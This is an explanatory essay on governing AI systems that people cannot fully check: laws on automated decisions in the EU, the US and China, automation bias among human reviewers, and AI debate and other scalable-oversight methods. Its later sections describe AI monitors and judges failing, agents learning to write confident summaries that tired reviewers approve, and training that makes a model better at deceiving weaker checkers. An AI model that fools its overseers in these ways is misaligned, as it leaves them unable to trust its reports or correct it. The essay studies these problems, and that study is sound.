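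Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm only when people use it, and that use spreads much more slowly than new models appear. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The two researchers examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas.

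One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a reason hospitals adopt complex models slowly. But the case also somewhat weakens their argument, because hospitals were using the tool before outsiders exposed the problem.

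Their figures on use are getting old. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Programming has changed much faster since then, but it may be a poor guide to hospitals or courts. It is unusually easy to automate because programmers can test the result at once.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two add that many limits on AI come from laws, budgets and professional rules, which an AI system cannot remove by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it the aims people want it to have, and that such control doesn't look particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face the following year suggests that control is harder than they thought, though not that it is impossible.

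Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising money for charity, but the donors were giving away part of a £1 gift from researchers, which was hardly against their interests, so the prediction has not yet been disproved. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

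### Experts and markets that nobody fully understands

People already depend on knowledge they don't have. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or justified every part of it. A reader who refused to believe anything she couldn't check herself would end up with fewer true beliefs. On this view, someone who relies on a well-tested AI system is doing what scientists have done for generations.

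The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point about markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it. They don't need to know why tin is scarce. The price combines knowledge that no single person has, and Hayek thought a central planner could never collect it all. People therefore benefit every day from a system whose workings nobody can fully follow.

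Both comparisons work well where the difficulty is volume. No one can read a million lines of code, but if a different engineer understands each part, the situation resembles Hardwig's physics paper. The comparisons work less well for reasoning that people can't follow. Somebody understood each part of Hardwig's paper, and somebody in Hayek's example knew that the mine had closed, but an incomprehensible model may include a step that nobody understands. People can accept even this, as they do when doctors prescribe lithium, provided they can see whether patients get better.

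Markets and experts also have checks that AI may lack. A manufacturer who misjudges the demand for tin loses money, and a physicist can embarrass a rival by finding his mistake. If most institutions use a few similar models, as Kolt expects of legal AI, a second opinion is less useful. Hayek's argument favours many competing AI systems over a single system that decides what everybody sees, because the single system would have the planner's power. His argument also depends on prices reflecting what people want and can pay for. Kulveit and colleagues fear that prices would stop doing so if AI did most of the buying and selling.

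### Can the limits outside AI hold?

The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a possibility that researchers have proposed, not as something that has happened. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes it as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control could be expensive or impossible. According to heise, systems have become better at working on their own and the risk remains. The report came out in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, but people did not permanently lose control in that attack either.

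The two camps argue a great deal about speed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect superintelligence soon. It disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without alignment. Speed matters a lot to that dispute because courts and regulators would have little time to adapt if advanced AI spread within two or three years. It matters less to the dispute with Kulveit and colleagues, who assume gradual progress, because even forty years of slow adoption could end with institutions that no longer need people.

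The two sides also largely agree that institutions will delegate work to AI and that it will make mistakes people miss, but they disagree about whether people will be able to correct those mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor trust laws, budgets and professional rules to limit AI because these lie outside it. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that such limits depend on the people who apply them, who will also be delegating work to AI. A regulator can restrain a bank's AI system as long as her own staff can judge it. If she relies on a similar system to write her rules and read the bank's reports, her oversight still comes from outside the bank, but it now depends on AI.

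Today's evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because regulators and courts still consist mostly of people. A useful test would be whether institutions can manage without their AI systems. A tax office, for example, could switch its software off for a week every year to see how many cases its staff could still handle and whether they reached the same decisions. If the results stayed steady for a decade while the office delegated more, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If the staff did worse each year, or managers decided that the exercise had become too risky to hold, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

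## What do present laws require, and can they be met?

Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on laws to keep AI under control. Present laws make four main demands on organisations that use opaque software. These organisations may have to explain a decision to the person it affects, disclose information to the public or to researchers, assess the risks to society, or register the software with the state. Legislators wrote most of these laws to fight secrecy, so an organisation can often comply even if nobody understands its software. Few of the laws deal with output too large to review.

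### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The European Union's main rules on automated decisions are in its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 bars organisations from leaving important decisions about people to software alone, unless the person consents, a law allows it or a contract makes it necessary. Article 15 then lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

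For years, credit agencies could avoid these rules. SCHUFA, the largest such agency in Germany, gave banks a score for each loan applicant. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because SCHUFA kept the method secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In such cases, SCHUFA must therefore explain the score to the applicant.

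A second case settled what the explanation has to contain. It builds on SCHUFA, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or a detailed list of every step in the calculation is not enough. The judges suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

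Suppose the phone company accepts customers with at least 600 points and this customer has 560. A good letter would tell him that the software used his age, his two recent changes of address and an unpaid bill. It would add that the bill lowered his score by 50 points, so the company would have accepted him without it. He could then show that he had paid the bill, or pay it and apply again.

For any model it can run, a firm can work out that last part by removing the bill and running the model again, so the ruling doesn't outlaw neural networks. But a list of such changes may not describe the "principles actually applied" inside a model that its engineers can't interpret. The firm also chooses which changes to report. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a customer can be combined in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, so a firm could report a few changes that are true but unhelpful.

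The ruling does much more to limit secrecy. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not make it a general rule that trade secrets prevail. If Wisconsin had followed this procedure, a judge would have examined the weights in COMPAS before deciding what to tell Loomis.

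### Decisions in which a person has the last word

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions give people less protection if an official makes the final decision and doesn't rely strongly on the software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of this gap. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, even if a person takes part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Someone affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights.

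Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an EU law called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and guidance.

On its face, the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones Article 86. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* that anyone who assumes a blanket extension may overlook duties that still apply.

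However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes credit scoring high-risk, is among the provisions postponed until December 2027. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that date. A bank can therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet, so it owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant can reply that the legislators would have postponed the right itself if they had wanted to delay it.

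No court appears to have settled the question. The bank's reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 6 also exempts some systems that pose little risk, and without that article nobody can tell which systems Article 86 covers. Until a court decides, an applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR.

The AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. A bank that keeps its 2025 model unchanged might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply, so a family in the Dutch parents' position could wait almost four more years for an explanation.

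Some American laws give similar rights. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to state their main reasons for refusing credit. From 1 January 2027, privacy rules that California adopted in 2025 will entitle people to an explanation when a business uses software to make an important decision about them, for example on a loan, a home or a job. The rules cover only software that replaces or nearly replaces a person's judgement. A business can avoid them by having somebody review each decision, but the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and have the power to change the decision.

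Illinois law requires less but covers more cases. Since 1 January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, even if a manager makes the final decision. Applicants learn that AI was used, but not how it assessed their applications.

### Disclosure to the public and to researchers

The main European law for social networks is the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires a platform to describe in its terms and conditions the main criteria its recommender system uses and why some matter more than others. A few paragraphs are probably enough to comply, which is much less than X disclosed when it published its weights in August. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the user.

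Such a feed works even if nobody understands the algorithmic one. But the experiment on X suggests that people may use a right to switch the algorithm off too late, after it has influenced whom they follow.

The DSA also entitles outside researchers to study public posts on these large platforms, and national regulators can approve researchers' requests for internal records needed to study risks to society. With such records, they could find out how many people saw a false story because software recommended it, which nobody could establish after the Southport attack.

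This duty has already led to a penalty. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, as Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its public record of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable. It also found that X put so many obstacles in researchers' way that it undermined research into several risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. All three breaches concerned secrecy or deception, and the Commission could establish them without working out how X's recommender system selects content.

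X appealed in February 2026, arguing that the Commission had violated its right to due process. It has also begun to comply. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to widen researchers' access, which an independent auditor will check, according to Gulf News' *Washington backs X in landmark challenge to EU digital services fine*. In September the American government asked the EU's General Court for permission to support the appeal. It accuses the Commission of trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction. American officials often call the DSA censorship. A spokesman for the Commission replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026).

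"Censorship" is a poor description of this fine, because the Commission didn't punish X for carrying or removing any opinion. The charge is more plausible against the DSA's duty to reduce risks to public debate, since a cautious platform might hide lawful posts to avoid a fine.

The AI Act also requires a simpler disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear that they are machines, one of the transparency duties described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). This prevents one kind of deception but, judging by the persuasion experiments, does little to make chatbots less persuasive.

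American states have focused on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state.

| State law | Main duty | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Employers disclose their use of AI in decisions about staff | 1 January 2026 |
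| California, frontier AI act | Developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| California, rules on automated decisions | Businesses explain important automated decisions on request | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

A reporting deadline is one of the few legal remedies for a delay like the one in the Medicare case, though a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. California's law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or deception by a model that substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare agent injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the incident.

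An audit can detect possible bias in software even when nobody understands how the software works. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that allows employers to use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of these figures, which can reveal a disparity to investigate but not its cause.

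The law is weak because employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers only software that replaces a person's judgement or substantially assists it. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders couldn't tell which. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had found one violation among 32 companies, while his own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

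### Assessing risks to society

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require more than disclosure. At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to society, such as harm to public debate, elections and public security. They must then reduce these risks, for instance by changing how they rank content, and pay for an independent audit. A platform can do much of this without understanding its own model, by changing the ranking for some users and measuring the effects.

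But the company makes the first assessment itself. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports. None of them assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photos. One of the reports had rated the spread of sexual images of children on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or closely enough connected to it. The employers in New York were similarly free to decide what the law covered.

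On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks from Grok. It also widened an investigation of X that it had opened in December 2023 to cover all the risks to society from X's recommender system, including the switch to a system based on Grok, according to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). In early December, Vergnolle still described the Grok case as undecided, and there appears to be no decision on the recommender either. The older investigation has lasted almost three years, and X has since replaced the recommender it first covered.

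The Commission has got further with TikTok, but that case concerns mental health. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risk that its feed draws people into "rabbit holes", such as endless videos about sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with such videos, the more of them the software recommends.

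According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, TikTok could give more weight to what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, and test the software regularly. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok calls the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

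These changes address the problem of systems people cannot understand more directly than an explanation would. Even if nobody knows why the model shows a particular girl her fortieth video about dieting, TikTok can stop rewarding it for keeping her watching, and researchers can then check whether it shows users like her fewer such videos. This approach works only for harms that people can identify and measure, and a subtle shift in political opinion is harder to measure than a feed full of dieting videos.

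Enforcement is slow. By early December 2026, the Commission had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but fined only three companies, including the Chinese online retailers Temu (200 million euros) and AliExpress (550 million euros), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics think the Commission is too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram because their owner, Meta, had promised changes.

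The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the AI Act. The Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. According to EUR-Lex, it can inspect a company's premises, question its staff, appoint outside experts, and order the company to provide access to its systems and explain them. These powers should help where a company is hiding something. If the company's own engineers don't understand a system, ordering them to explain it won't work, but the outside experts could run their own tests.

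### Filing with the state in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. They report the algorithm's purpose and type, and submit their own assessment of its security. The regulator published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from services such as the shop Taobao and the video app Douyin.

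The rules also give users and delivery drivers some protection. Companies must let people turn off personalised recommendations, and may not use algorithms to unfairly charge customers different prices. Delivery firms must protect their drivers' interests when software assigns orders and sets delivery times and pay.

One argument for making companies file their algorithms with the government is that it could help keep public order. After an attack like the one in Southport, a government that already knew which algorithms could spread a false name to millions would know whom to contact. It might prevent a riot by getting the name off the trending lists within minutes. The Chinese rules also require companies to act against illegal content and stop it from spreading, so the regulator doesn't need to wait for a three-year investigation.

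China has since extended these controls to newer technology. Rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes, took effect in January 2023, and rules on public chatbots and other generative AI followed in August. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Technical guidance from 2024 shows how a state can control a model without understanding it. Testers choose at least 1,000 questions from a larger collection, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. They also ask questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To stop companies from making a model refuse almost everything, the guidance limits refusals to 5 per cent of the questions it should answer.

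A similar test could check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. In China, however, unacceptable answers include those that incite subversion of the state or damage the country's image. In January 2025, users found that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The 2022 rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values" in their recommendations and trending lists.

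A government can therefore use the same power against a false rumour or a justified protest. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, and censors removed videos of the protests. There is no public evidence that the filings helped the censors, but a register of algorithms that can mobilise people would be as useful for suppressing criticism as for preventing riots.

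The state sees the full filings, but citizens see only short public descriptions. The European rules could be misused too, but X can ask judges outside the Commission to annul its fine. Chinese companies have a formal right to challenge regulators in court, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to try.

### Does transparency produce understanding?

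*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by the media scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford, is the best-known critique of transparency as a remedy. They argue that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and list ten limits of transparency. Disclosure changes little if those who receive it have no power to act on it. It can leave individuals to protect themselves when they have neither the time nor the skill to do so. An organisation can publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. A system may also change before anyone has finished studying it.

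Recent disclosures show that publishing information does not ensure that people can understand it. Some readers misunderstood even the weights that X published for its recommendation algorithm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file their reasons each time they remove or restrict a post, and the public database of these filings now holds billions of entries, far more than anyone could read.

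Ananny and Crawford oppose keeping systems secret. They want people to examine the whole arrangement of software, staff, users and institutions, and to ask who has power over it. On their view, an investigation of the Dutch benefits affair has to cover the repayment rule as well as the risk model.

Disclosure can help people who never read it. Few citizens study a company's accounts, but auditors and journalists do, and their work protects those who don't. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) for "qualified transparency", in which experts examine information withheld from the public, so that companies can keep legitimate secrets. The Court of Justice took a similar approach when it told companies to show disputed trade secrets to a judge. By contrast, the tribunal did not publish its rulings on Robodebt, so other victims' lawyers could not use them.

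However, experts need more than the code. In *Artificial Intelligence and Imperceptible Governance via Opinion Formation*, the philosopher of religion Johan Eddebo and the legal scholar Anna-Sara Lind describe a "double intransparency" on social networks, where outsiders can't see the algorithm or easily examine its effects. X's publication of its code reduces the first problem, and the DSA's right to data could reduce the second. Even when experts can't interpret a model at all, they can study its effects on people.

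But even good records of what people saw often can't show what effect it had. Measuring the effect takes an experiment, such as the one by Gauthier and colleagues, and the DSA gives researchers no right to make a platform run one.

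## Can human reviewers or other AI systems keep these systems in check?

Many laws on automated decisions rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems and calls for overseers to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

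### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

One worrying experiment suggests that even experienced human reviewers may miss an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes the experiment, in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so a real product that makes fewer mistakes might do less harm.

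Training doesn't stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors who got the normal suggestions scored 84.9 per cent, while those who got suggestions with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without it.

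Other studies found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the other in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

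The reviewers' expertise probably explains part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on their usual kind of work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that heart specialists caught most of the false statements made by the medical system AMIE, and that specialists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall.

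Reviewers can also miss more errors when reporting them takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that software had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a mistake accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. To make flagging mistakes easier, an office could let reviewers reject an answer with one click and have somebody else correct it.

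### Can review make decisions worse?

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers catch 120 of the mistakes but also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 294. With the 80 mistakes they missed, that makes 374 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as without review. As the software becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions they might wrongly overturn.

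In the philosophy talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight for a related reason, which is that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice just when they need it most. He thinks people who know they do this should commit in advance to follow the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

His argument works where somebody has measured the software's accuracy on the same kind of case. Without that measurement it is dangerous, because a person who has promised to follow the software can't react when conditions change. A hospital that sent pneumonia patients with asthma home would have been following a very accurate model. A sensible compromise would be to let reviewers overturn a decision only for reasons the software could not have considered, and to check whether the overturned decisions were wrong.

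### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineers. Each saw eight AI answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The researchers divided them into five groups, each of which got a different kind of explanation:

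| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures are a little more favourable, since an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. Presenting arguments on both sides worked best against wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so the difference between 54 and 47 per cent could easily be due to chance.

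Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, they answered 48.8 per cent correctly but were more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so most would probably have done better by always accepting its answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations made people rely on AI more without making them more accurate.

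The most positive result is small. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, enough to take somebody who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time to about 63.5 per cent. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that explanations reduce blind trust when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. If software flags a contract as invalid and identifies a contradiction between clauses 3 and 14, a lawyer can read both clauses in a minute. An explanation that the contract resembles others that courts have rejected gives her nothing to check. A legal right to an explanation is therefore more useful if the explanation has to contain something the person can verify.

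### Rules that require a human in the loop

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argued that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty software. If an official approves 200 benefit decisions an hour, for example, she has 18 seconds for each. The agency can truthfully tell a court that a person made every decision, and can blame her when one is wrong. Green wants agencies to show, before they use the software, that it suits the task and that the planned form of review works.

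*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that reviewing AI can make people worse at reviewing it. The paper builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. AI agents add a new problem because they ask for permission so often that people get tired of reading the requests and start approving them automatically. Some programmers also treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

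If a company treats reviewers' approvals as a sign of good work and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would then approve even more of the agents' work.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that relies partly on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. The Polish study of doctors who had got used to AI is more direct evidence that skills can fade. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people using a search engine judge documents, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again.

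Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose work even when the reviewer is tired. Employers can limit shifts, rotate staff, and make sure that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. They can also plant known errors to estimate how many real ones a reviewer misses. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors a month and the reviewer catches 12, or 60 per cent. If the reviewer also catches 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, so about 20 were missed. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and a manager could misuse the results.

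These measures help reviewers handle the volume of material by making better use of their limited attention, but they do little when reviewers can't follow a system's reasoning. Even an alert reviewer then needs another way to check the answer.

### Debate between two AI systems

One proposed way to check such answers is to have another AI system look for mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a method called debate in 2018, when they worked at OpenAI. It works as follows:

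1. Two AI systems defend different answers to the same question.
2. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument.
3. They break the disputed step into smaller ones until they reach something the judge can check.
4. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks a winner. Developers can reward the winner in training.

Suppose two systems add up 1,024 receipts and get different totals. Each has to give a subtotal for the first 512 receipts and another for the rest. Since the totals differ, at least one pair of subtotals must differ, so the systems divide that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt. The judge reads it and finds out which system was wrong about it, without adding up the other 1,023.

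Debate can therefore help when there is too much information for people to check. It can also help when people cannot understand the information, but only if the dispute comes down to a step that the judge understands. Two systems that disagree about whether a policy will make a country happier in 20 years may never reach such a step.

The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt this, though the AI in those experiments had no opponent to expose its false claims.

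In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judges could see only the passages the debaters quoted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. It recorded the judges' beliefs before the debate so that what they already knew would not count as a benefit of the debate.

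| Judges | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2024 | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models, 2024 | 48% | 76% |
| People, 2026 | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, 2026 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2026 | 85% | 79% |

The human judges improved in both studies, but in the newer one they still got about two questions in five wrong after the debate. That paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. The results for AI judges were mixed. The two in the table had less room to improve because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Claude's decline could also be due to chance.

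Another study from 2024, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that debate is most useful when the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. In those cases, debate clearly helped compared with letting the judge answer alone, but it helped less reliably in others. A judge who has not seen a document can check a quotation from it, but people judging a system far more capable than themselves would face the harder problem of lacking ability.

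Weak judges may do better if the AI systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly worsened those of stronger judges. However, if both systems make the same mistake, they can easily agree on it, and the judge will not hear about it.

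### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems, using a strong model to write solutions and a weaker one to check them. They rewarded the strong model in some rounds for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the checker on both kinds so that it would accept fewer wrong ones, and repeated the process.

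People with little time to check solutions also gradually got better at judging the honest ones. But when the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. However, the model trained to write readable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correct answers alone.

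This method directly addresses the problem that people cannot understand the systems' output, and shorter checks would also help reviewers handle the volume. But people also became worse at spotting the deliberately wrong solutions, so the same training can produce a model that is better at deceiving them. The developers have to release the honest version, and outsiders have to trust that they did. The researchers also relied on the known answers to school mathematics problems to decide what to reward, and no such list of answers exists for foreign policy.

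### Who checks the checker?

An AI system that can follow reasoning too complex for humans may be just as hard to understand. If people need a second system to check the first, they will need a third to check the second. Adding more checkers won't solve this problem unless people can judge at least one of them.

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 takes a while, but anybody can confirm in a few seconds that 101 × 103 is correct. A simple checker is enough for such tasks and for formal proofs. But checking a medical diagnosis or an economic forecast may take as much knowledge as producing it.

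Researchers have also studied chains of oversight, in which each AI system oversees one slightly stronger than itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. They estimated how often it would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would normally score 10 out of 11 points. The estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games, and it fell as the gap grew. Games are a crude model of real oversight, but these results give little support to the hope that such chains could safely oversee systems of any strength.

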